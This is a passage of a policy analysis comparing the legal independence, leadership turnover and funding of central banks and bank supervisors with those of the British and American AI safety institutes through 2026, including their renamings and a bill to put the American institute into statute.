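A central bank's independence score is a poor guide to the independence of bank supervision. *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) reports that the central bank isn't the supervisor in about a third of countries, and some countries have a highly independent central bank and a supervisor with little independence, or the reverse.

Work at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) provided the framework for measuring supervisors' independence separately. In *Regulatory and Supervisory Independence and Financial Stability*, Quintyn and Taylor (2002) argued that supervisors need independence for the same reasons as monetary policymakers, and that bad supervisory arrangements had deepened several banking crises. They divided independence into four parts: regulatory (writing the rules), supervisory (applying them to particular banks),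 institutional (the agency's separation from the government and its leaders' job security), and budgetary (control over its money).

In the Bank of England working paper *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) tested whether banks are safer when their regulators and supervisors are more independent. They matched legal reforms in 43 countries between 1999 and 2019 with the accounts of more than 3,000 banks. Their main measure was the share of a bank's lending on which borrowers had fallen behind or stopped paying. They preferred this to a count of banking crises, which leaves out any crisis that a supervisor prevented.

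After reforms that made supervisors more independent, banks had fewer bad loans and less volatile returns. They also became more efficient, and their profits did not fall. But they lent less, which suggests that independent supervisors were stricter. The gains in safety may therefore have partly come from stricter lending that hurt people and firms that could no longer borrow.

Sowerbutts describes a later version with 98 countries. A one-unit increase in the index of supervisory independence was associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in bad loans, for example from 5% to 4.6% of a bank's loans. The researchers found no such relationship when they used a standard index of central bank independence instead. The association with supervisory independence was stronger where the central bank was the supervisor, but it also held for separate agencies. Bank safety evidently depends on the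 supervisor's own independence, not on the central bank's freedom to set interest rates.

Using data on individual banks reduces the problem of reverse causation but doesn't remove it. One bank's bad loans are unlikely to prompt a national reform, but countries often reform supervision after a crisis, as Japan and South Korea did after theirs in the 1990s, and bad loans usually fall as a crisis passes, whoever is supervising. The researchers control for economic growth and credit growth, which should capture some of this recovery but perhaps not all of it. Sowerbutts adds that the results for crisis periods are less robust, and that crises are too rare to show whether independence prevents them. A World Bank blog post on the research concludes that protecting supervisors from political pressure "improves financial stability", which is plausible but a stronger claim than the data can support.

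The index also has no separate category for freedom in dealing with a particular bank, which Quintyn and Taylor had listed. It does cover the appointment and removal of the agency's head, separation from the government, freedom to write technical rules, and the role of politicians in approving the budget. The omission matters because the pre-election delays that Brown and Dinç found involve decisions about particular banks.

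Supervisors can also come under pressure without a change in the law. Fraccaroli and colleagues mention the 2017 dispute over a second term for the governor of the Bank of Italy, whom some politicians criticised for the bank's record as a supervisor. He kept his post, so the episode would not show up in either a legal index or a turnover rate, although other supervisors may have become more careful because of it.

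Core Principle 2, one of the Basel Committee's 29 principles for effective banking supervision, calls for supervisors to have operational independence, adequate resources and a budget process that doesn't undermine their autonomy, and to be accountable for how they use these. The IMF and the World Bank regularly assess countries' compliance. Sowerbutts reports that 80% of countries fall short on independence, and that compliance is lower for this principle than for any other. These assessments include many countries outside the Committee, so the figure doesn't measure the independence of its own members. But the lower compliance means that governments have been readier to adopt the Committee's other principles than to give up control of the supervisors who apply them.

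## Legal mandates and the renaming of the UK and US institutes

An agency's statute determines who must agree to change its task, though it is a poor guide to how often politicians interfere with the agency. Changing the task of a major central bank requires the agreement of a legislature or, for the European Central Bank (ECB), of every EU member state. A single minister can change the task of the British or American AI institute, and in 2025 a minister in each country changed the institute's name and priorities in a single announcement.

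### Who has to agree to a change

The Federal Reserve's task comes from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. In 1977, Congress changed the Fed's goals to maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. A president who wants different goals needs Congress to pass a new act, and 60 of the 100 senators must normally vote to end debate before the Senate can pass it.

The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Bank to keep prices stable and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. Parliament can amend the act by a simple majority, which most British governments have. Ministers also have some discretion under the act. At least once a year the Treasury must write to the Bank to define price stability and describe the government's economic policy. In 2003 the Chancellor used this power to move the inflation target to a different price index, and in 2021 a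 later Chancellor added the transition to net zero emissions to the description of economic policy. The Treasury can also direct the Bank on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", but the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used that power.

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the ECB and the national central banks from seeking or taking instructions from governments or EU institutions. Every member state would have to ratify any amendment to it, so the ECB's mandate is the hardest of the three to change.

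Among the AI institutes, Korea's has the clearest basis in statute. It opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute. A month later the National Assembly passed a framework law on AI with an article on the institute and its tasks, which include analysing risks and researching evaluation methods. The law took effect in January 2026, after the presidency had passed to the opposing party. But the article only says the science minister "may" operate such an institute, so a minister who lost interest could probably let it decline without breaking the law.

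Japan's institute has a weaker basis because it rests on a government decision. Its host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, has its own statute, but Japan's 2025 AI law created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and did not establish the institute.

| Body | Source of its task | Who can change the task |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | EU treaties | All member states together |
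| Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve Act | Congress, normally with the president's signature |
| Bank of England | Bank of England Act 1998 | Parliament; the Treasury defines the inflation target |
| Korea's institute | Framework law on AI | National Assembly; the minister may choose not to operate it |
| Japan's institute | Government decision | The government |
| UK institute | Executive decision | The Secretary of State |
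| US institute | Executive action | The Commerce Secretary or the president |

### The British renaming

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The change didn't need a vote in Parliament. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave national security and protection from crime as the main reasons. The new name would reflect a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The department also hoped that greater public confidence in AI would increase its use and so help the economy grow.

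The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the release. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's claim was wrong about the written mandate, because the founding paper had listed bias among the harms to study, but it was more accurate about the institute's research.

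Bias had been a small part of what the institute published. Some early findings in February 2024 included examples of biased output, but its results for five language models that May covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, the models' ability to carry out tasks on their own, and the strength of their safeguards. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, mainly on biology, cyber-attacks and software development.

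This work continued under the new name. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered the same dangers, along with loss of human control, political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. Some research on harms to society therefore survived, though bias no longer had a clear place in it. In July 2025 the institute had also launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

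Publications are an imperfect test because the institute shares some results only with companies and officials, and nobody can count the studies of bias its researchers might otherwise have done. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 analysis, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for their newest models listed several vulnerabilities the British institute had discovered. Kyle's claim seems to have been correct, at least for model testing.

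### The British promise of a statute

In November 2024, three months before the renaming, Kyle promised that the government would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The legislation would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund and oversee but do not run from day to day. He said this status would give the institute the independence to act in the interests of British citizens.

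The government missed that deadline. In April 2026 the institute still relied on voluntary agreements, and it continues to describe itself as part of the department. The renaming went ahead because a minister could decide it alone, while the protection needed time in Parliament.

The Chancellor announced in May 1997 that the Bank of England would set interest rates, but the act that made this law did not take effect until June 1998. For about a year, the Bank's independence depended on the government keeping its promise. The government also promised the AI institute independence, but ministers did not begin treating it as an arm's-length body while they prepared the law.

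### The American institute in 2025

The American institute was more exposed, because it had begun as part of President Biden's AI policy. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The new administration's plans for the institute were unclear when its first director left that February, as CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported. The Commerce Department could still keep the institute after the revocation, because Congress had given NIST, the institute's parent agency, a role in AI standards in 2020.

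On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had served as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint did not fit the institute well, because it had never had regulatory power.

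Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* gives a fairly full list of the new tasks:

- helping companies develop voluntary security standards, together with NIST's laboratories;
- making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security;
- assessing American and foreign AI systems, how widely people use the foreign ones, and whether these contain backdoors (hidden ways in) or other covert malicious behaviour;
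- working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

Lutnick also gave the institute its duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In his statement, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, he told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He may have meant "demonstrable" to exclude more speculative dangers, such as people losing control of an AI system, but the statement did not explicitly rule them out.

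CAISI continued testing models, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators could see what the underlying model could do. That month the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the terms of earlier testing partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which criticised their performance and security, also reflected the new interest in foreign systems.

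In 2026, about a year after the institute's first renaming, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of a related consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists its six task groups, one of which covers the bias and limitations of generative tools. The American government had therefore not removed bias from NIST's work entirely, though the group's existence is weak evidence of this because the consortium has published very little about its activities.

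### "Super Intelligence" and the third name

The second American renaming came from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" as far as the law permits. Agencies also must not "acknowledge" the older terms in any applicable setting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than people.

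The order applies to official communications and other non-statutory documents, and for now it defines "Super Intelligence" by the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Officials had 60 days to develop a possible new definition. By the day after the order, NIST's web page on the subject, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*.

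The institute had a third name by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The "AI" in the acronym now stands for "Advancing Innovation" rather than "artificial intelligence".

Other changes that year affected the institute more. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. This was more than three months before the order, while the institute was still called CAISI. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report to it informally.

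### A lost mandate or the price of survival

Critics see the 2025 renaming of the American institute as a real loss. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, notes that the original institute was meant to develop the science of AI safety with academics and civil society groups. The new one was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. A group worried about discrimination in hiring software, for example, would have less reason to expect the new institute to consider its concerns.

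Oduro also gives evidence that the narrowing began earlier, with work on bias losing ground under Biden before the institute was renamed. At the first public workshop on the institute in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. She asked for civil society's concerns to be part of every group's work, but the society and technology group instead became one on safety and security.

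The more favourable interpretation is that the new name helped the institute survive. Trump had revoked the order behind it and no statute required it, so the new administration could easily have closed it. Dropping "safety" and taking on the assessment of Chinese models gave the administration reasons to keep it, and the researchers could continue testing for biological and cyber risks. The 40 evaluations are good evidence that useful work survived. It is much less certain that the new name saved the institute, because the administration might have kept a small testing unit under any name.

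This interpretation doesn't fit the British case well. The government had recently promised to strengthen its institute, so there was no obvious threat to the institute's existence. Kyle may have wanted to stay close to Washington, since both countries had declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration that week. But the emphasis on security also suited the government because it wanted the public to trust AI and use it more.

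Both interpretations probably give the name too much weight, since an institute can keep most of its work through a renaming and later lose much of its importance without another change of name. In mid-2026 Transformer judged that the American institute was not under threat but had been "sidelined". The institute had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the administration used export controls to block the model, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. The institute was still responsible for testing models for security risks, but officials could ignore the results.

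### The bill to write the American institute into law

Congress has considered giving the institute a basis in statute under two administrations. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which proposed a center whose stated purpose included evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed the bill, but it did not become law before that Congress ended.

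Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, a successor to the 2024 bill, on 18 June 2026, with the Democrat Valerie Foushee among the co-sponsors. The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) describes the purpose in almost the same words as the earlier bill but omits "robustness, resilience, and safety". The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. The bill would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, giving the institute yet another name. This would put "AI" back into the name, since the order on "Super Intelligence" covers only non-statutory documents.

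The House Science Committee's working text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the center to measure security risks from AI and evaluate American and foreign systems. If it were enacted, a Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish the center or drop those tasks by announcement. Transformer argues that codifying the center's role would help insulate it from political influence and might attract more talented staff.

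That protection would be narrow. The Secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limits on dismissal, and the director could choose whether to publish an evaluation. This text would allow a repeat of the institute's loss of a director in April 2026 and the halt to publication in June. The center would have no power to regulate, and no government body could regulate companies using information they gave the center. Companies would still decide whether to submit a model for testing. The center would also have to support American leadership in AI, a goal broad enough for a new Secretary to change the center's priorities considerably without going back to Congress.

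The text also expires five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, it would still be in force at the change of president in January 2029 and would lapse in December 2031. American central banking began with similar time limits. The First and Second Banks of the United States each had a twenty-year charter. Congress declined to renew the first in 1811. It voted to renew the second in 1832, but President Jackson vetoed the renewal and the charter ran out in 1836. The regional Federal Reserve Banks also started with twenty-year charters, which Congress made permanent in 1927. An expiry date helps the institute's opponents, because they only have to block a renewal.

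The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* reports that the committee adopted at least two other amendments by voice vote, so the approved version differs somewhat from the working text.

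The committee approved this bill unanimously, but by 17 September neither it nor the other AI bills the committee had approved had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte suggested that leaders might combine the bills for a vote in December. In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

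*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), published in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on 24 November, reports that Obernolte still hoped to pass AI legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. The version it describes would give the institute $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, the same annual amount as Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would also override many state AI laws, which is much more contentious than giving the institute a statutory basis. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

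## Terms of office, removal of leaders and staff continuity

Even if H.R. 9363 became law, the Commerce Secretary could dismiss the American institute's director at any time. The leaders of the Federal Reserve and the ECB have far more job security.

### Long terms and limits on dismissal

The Fed's Board of Governors has seven members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Full terms last 14 years and are staggered so that one ends every two years. If every governor served a full term, a president could fill two seats in four years and would need a second term in office to fill a majority. Governors often leave early, so presidents usually fill more seats.

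Staggering the governors' terms would achieve little if a new president could dismiss all seven at once. The Federal Reserve Act therefore allows removal only "for cause", which broadly means misconduct or unfitness for the job and excludes disagreement over interest rates.

The Fed's chair serves a four-year term that the president can renew, so a chair who wants to stay has more reason than the other governors to please the president. The six members of the ECB's Executive Board don't have this incentive, because their eight-year terms can't be renewed. The EU leaders who appoint them can't dismiss them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can do that, and only if the ECB asks.

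The same court protects the governors of the national central banks. In 2018 Latvian investigators arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of bribery and barred him from his duties. The court lifted the ban a year later because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct, and he went back to work. In 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery. Strong protection from politicians can therefore also keep in office an official who ought to leave.

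### Governors who leave after a change of government

Cukierman and Webb (1995), in *Political Influence on the Central Bank*, measured the share of political transitions that were followed within six months by a new central bank governor. They called this share the central bank's political vulnerability. If a country has five political transitions and the governor is replaced within six months of two of them, its score is 0.4.

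Governors were more likely to lose their posts in those six months than at other times. Vulnerability was higher in developing countries than in industrial ones, and higher after a change of regime, such as a coup, than after one prime minister succeeded another from the same party. Countries with higher vulnerability also tended to have higher and less steady inflation, though political upheaval could cause both the vulnerability and the inflation.

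### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

No president had tried to dismiss a Fed governor until August 2025, when President Trump announced he was firing Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038. The head of the federal housing finance agency had publicly accused her of mortgage fraud. Trump demanded her resignation and then wrote that he had "reason to believe" she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. Cook denied the allegations and called them a pretext for removing her over interest rates, according to The Korea Herald's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*.

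In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let President Trump remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continued. The government had argued that only the president could judge what counts as cause. The majority replied that this would let him dismiss a governor for any reason or none. It also rejected the government's fallback argument that "cause" sets a very low bar and Cook's argument that it sets a very high one.

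The majority instead called for a "substantial threshold", under which courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main issue is whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit for office or the president only wants a "more congenial" replacement. The majority reasoned that if governors could be removed for any past misstep, they would have that in mind when they voted.

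The justices ruled on the narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook a proper chance to answer. He owed her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* explains that a governor's removal cannot take effect without notice and a hearing. The justices did not decide whether Trump had cause, so he can try again. He promised "appropriate action" on the day of the ruling.

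The ruling makes dismissal slow and public, the sort of barrier Rogoff had in mind when he defended delegation. It doesn't stop other kinds of pressure. In January 2026 the administration had opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, which it later dropped.

### What remains of protection at other agencies

On the same day, the justices ended this protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he claimed none of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

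In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with President Trump. They reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises that power. They also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners.

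CBS News reports in *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* that more than two dozen agencies led by boards or commissions had similar protection. The Congressional Research Service concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* that this protection has probably ended at agencies whose members can sue in federal court, issue binding regulations and decide cases. Cook stayed in office throughout her lawsuit, whereas the Supreme Court suspended the order to reinstate Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed FTC commissioners.

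The Fed's exemption depends on the history of American central banking and the need to keep politics out of monetary policy, so it is less certain that the exemption covers the Fed's role in bank supervision. According to the majority opinion, as analysed by the law firm Jones Day (2026), Congress cannot give the Fed further regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". In her dissent, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether all the Fed's existing regulatory powers were connected closely enough to monetary policy. Supervision is an obvious candidate for that challenge because, like the FTC's work, it involves writing and enforcing rules.

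For now, the Federal Reserve governors' job security covers both monetary policy and bank supervision because the same people do both. It does not clearly cover leadership posts within the board, and Michael Barr stepped down as head of supervision in early 2025 while remaining a governor. Other bank supervisors have less job security; the president could already dismiss the head of the OCC after giving the Senate reasons.

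The director of an AI testing institute might be easier to protect from removal than an FTC commissioner. The institute writes no binding rules and cannot sue anyone, and the justices left open whether the president must control an agency that exercises no executive power. Jones Day also describes the general rule as covering principal officers, the most senior rank of appointee, and a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary would rank lower. But no court has decided such a case. If Congress gave the institute power to block a model's release, it would be much more like the FTC, and its director might be easier to remove.

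### The American institute's directors

Elizabeth Kelly became the American institute's first director in February 2024, after working on economic policy in President Biden's White House. She left a year later, within three weeks of Trump taking office. The institute then appears to have had no permanent director for about fourteen months, during which its name changed for the first time.

In April 2026 the AI researcher Collin Burns took the job and lost it within days. According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, he was asked to resign after White House officials learned that he had worked at Anthropic. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, describes him as "fired". The administration clashed with Anthropic that year.

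Someone who has recently worked for a company arguably should not judge its models, and the usual solution is to keep that person out of decisions about that company. If the institute's director had Cook's protection, officials would have had to show that his past job made him unfit and give him a chance to answer.

Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month. He had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration and then a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government. Fall resigned after three months, which the Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The department gave no reason, according to Financial Express (2026), but an official said that everyone had understood the appointment as interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps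 Down as CAISI Director*). If that is right, Burns is the only person since Kelly whom the government chose as a permanent director.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Officials said in July that they expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November Raman was still doing both jobs.

### The institute's turnover rate

Kelly's appointment and the Associated Press story of 8 November 2026 are 2.75 years apart. The turnover rate for that period depends on who counts as a head:

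| Method of counting | Changes | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out acting heads, Burns's few days and Fall's reportedly interim appointment | 1 | 0.36 |
| Count the departure of everyone who held the title of director | 3 | 1.09 |
| Count every handover, with the acting leadership before Burns as a single spell | 4 | 1.45 |

The second method is probably the fairest, because it includes the short appointments without counting each vacancy twice. It gives a higher rate than Argentina's central bank had between 1950 and 1989 (0.93), and all three results exceed the threshold of 0.20 to 0.25 that Cukierman and colleagues used. The Fed had seven changes of chair between 1951 and 2025, or just under 0.1 a year.

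However, any body that loses a single head in its first four years will exceed 0.25, and the central bank figures are averages over decades. The circumstances of the departures are more informative. Only Kelly's followed a change of president. Burns and Fall both took office and left under the same president and Commerce Secretary, so a fixed term longer than a president's would not have protected them unless the law also limited dismissal. Neither rule would have kept Fall in office if he wanted to leave.

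### The British institute's leaders

The British institute came through its first change of government with the same leaders. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had chaired its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, since June 2023 and was still the institute's chair in February 2025. The director at three points, with the politicians then in office, was:

| Date | Prime minister | Technology Secretary | Director |
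|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Michelle Donelan | Oliver Ilott |
| November 2024 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Peter Kyle | Oliver Ilott |
| December 2025 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Liz Kendall | Adam Beaumont (interim) |

Ilott was a civil servant, and Beaumont came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete, who was director in 2026 under a Labour government, had advised the Conservative prime minister Sunak on AI in 2023 and helped to set up the institute.

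The British institute changed director twice in three years, a turnover rate of 0.67 a year, or 0.33 without the interim director. Both figures are above the central bank threshold, even though neither change came soon after the election. Cukierman and Webb's measure distinguishes the two institutes better. The American institute scores 1 because it lost its director within six months of its only change of government, while the British institute scores 0 because it did not. Each score is based on a single election, so it is little more than a description of what happened.

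The difference probably comes more from the two countries' civil services than from the design of the institutes. A new American president fills about 4,000 political posts. In Britain, ministers and their political advisers leave after an election, while civil servants normally stay. The British institute benefited from that custom, though it had no legal protection of its own.

Its senior scientists stayed too. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined before the 2024 election and later became chief scientist. Jade Leung, previously at OpenAI, arrived when the organisation was still a taskforce and became its chief technology officer. In 2025 Starmer also made her his adviser on AI.

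### Whether the staff carry the work

Directors may matter less than the researchers who run the tests. The researchers know how to build an evaluation, which results to distrust and whom to call at each company, and a new director can't replace that knowledge quickly.

The American institute is a fairly hard test of this view, because the government cut its parent agency, NIST, soon after Kelly left. In February 2025 news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two of a federal job and have few rights of appeal. The institute was only a year old, so this threatened most of its staff. NIST then dismissed only dozens of people, but other employees accepted the administration's offer of paid resignation.

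The institute continued testing without a permanent director, which is good evidence that a capable staff can keep the technical work going for a year or more. It is less clear that they could do so indefinitely. La Nación calls the division "tiny" and mentions staff departures, and losing three or four people from a small team can end a line of work.

Researchers can't make decisions reserved for a director or a minister. When the administration halted publication in June 2026, the institute had a director and a working staff, but the researchers had no authority to publish on their own.

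Staff who stay in government may not keep the same task, either. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, CNA reported. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The three officials might have more influence there, but the institute would lose part of its senior staff even though they stayed in government.

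The British institute has a larger team, with more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, well above ordinary civil service pay. The American federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 for most career employees in 2025. Leading AI companies often advertise salaries at least twice as high, not counting shares, so both institutes can lose researchers for reasons unrelated to politics, even if those researchers are protected from dismissal.

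### The case for short appointments

High turnover can have advantages in a technical body. A researcher who doesn't want a career in government might still spend two years there on leave from a company or university. Methods for testing AI models change within months, so people who have recently built these models may find faults that a long-serving official would miss. American law lets universities and many non-profit organisations lend staff to federal agencies for two years, which can be extended by two more.

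DARPA, the US military's research agency, has relied on short appointments for decades. Its programme managers typically stay three to five years, and the agency treats this turnover as a way to bring in new ideas. But DARPA has permanent staff and an established place in the Defense Department, whereas the American AI institute has had little stable leadership or legal protection.

Short appointments do less damage when they end at different times. Suppose an institute has 60 testers who each stay for three years. If 20 arrive and 20 leave each year, the other 40 can train the newcomers, but if all 60 arrive together, the institute loses everyone in the same year. Staggered terms at the Fed prevent the same problem. The American institute was especially vulnerable in early 2025 because many of its staff had arrived at about the same time, so a single decision about probationary employees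 could have removed most of them.

People on short appointments also need another job afterwards, often at one of the companies whose models they test. Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025, within months of leaving an institute that had tested the company's models. There is no public evidence that this affected the testing, but a tester who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to write a damaging report about it. A required waiting period before joining such a company would reduce this risk, but it would also deter some of the experts whom short appointments are supposed to attract.

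## Budgets, reporting lines and the freedom to publish

A government can influence an agency without dismissing anyone, by cutting its budget, giving its staff instructions or stopping them from publishing their findings.

### Money that politicians don't vote on

The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income, mostly interest on the government bonds and mortgage securities it owns, and normally sends the rest to the Treasury. After it raised interest rates in 2022, it had to pay banks more on their deposits than its securities earned, and it lost about $114 billion in 2023 and $78 billion in 2024. It still didn't have to ask Congress for money, because a central bank can create the money it pays with. It suspended its payments to the Treasury until later earnings could cover the losses.

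Bank supervisors outside central banks can't create money, so many of them charge the banks. The AI institutes do neither.

| Body | Main source of money | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Income from its own securities | The Fed's board |
| European Central Bank | Its own income, and fees from the banks it supervises | The ECB's Governing Council |
| OCC (United States) | Fees from national banks | The head of the OCC |
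| BaFin (Germany) | Levies on the firms it supervises | A council that the finance ministry chairs |
| FSA (Japan) | National budget | Parliament |
| UK institute | Part of its department's multi-year budget | The Treasury and the department; Parliament votes the money each year |
| US institute | Yearly appropriation through NIST | Congress |

A supervisor funded by fees does not depend on yearly budget votes, but it can come to depend on the firms that pay the fees. Fees from Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, made up 12 to 15% of the income of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008. A Senate investigation later criticised the office for deferring to the bank.

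An independent income is also of little use if the agency's head doesn't want to spend it. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that its funding wouldn't need a yearly vote. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, whom President Trump had chosen, told the Fed that he would not take the next instalment. That July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Because the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will, the protection this funding arrangement gave the bureau depended on the president's support.

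### What the two institutes receive

The US institute received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In November, after that fiscal year had ended, the Associated Press still gave the annual figure as $10 million. If the institute spent nothing on computing, $10 million would pay the salaries of about 50 people at the top of the ordinary federal scale.

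The institute's budget stayed the same through a change of president, a new name and a new list of priorities, so a steady budget is poor evidence of a stable mandate. But a small budget limits what an institute can do, whatever its mandate. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the institute needed more money to attract experts for "tours of duty", who could easily earn more in private companies.

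The UK institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to a column in Mint. The £240 million must cover several years, since it would last just over three and a half years at that rate. That roughly matches the period covered by the government's 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' day-to-day budgets up to March 2029 and their investment budgets up to March 2030.

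In October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP does not say how many years the money covers, so its effect on the annual budget is uncertain. Spread evenly over three years, it would add £40 million a year and bring the annual budget to about £106 million.

Before that increase, the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. A few months earlier, Transformer had put the British budget at almost six times the American one, and the British staff at more than three times the American. By either estimate, the United States spends far less than Britain on testing the models of the leading AI companies, most of which are American.

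A multi-year budget gives the British institute some protection from yearly budget disputes during this parliament, so it can plan research and hire people beyond the current financial year. But ministers can still move money within a department, and the government plans another spending review in 2027. The next general election is due by August 2029, and the settlement for day-to-day spending runs out shortly before a new government might take office, so it offers little protection from that government.

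### Presidential instructions to independent agencies

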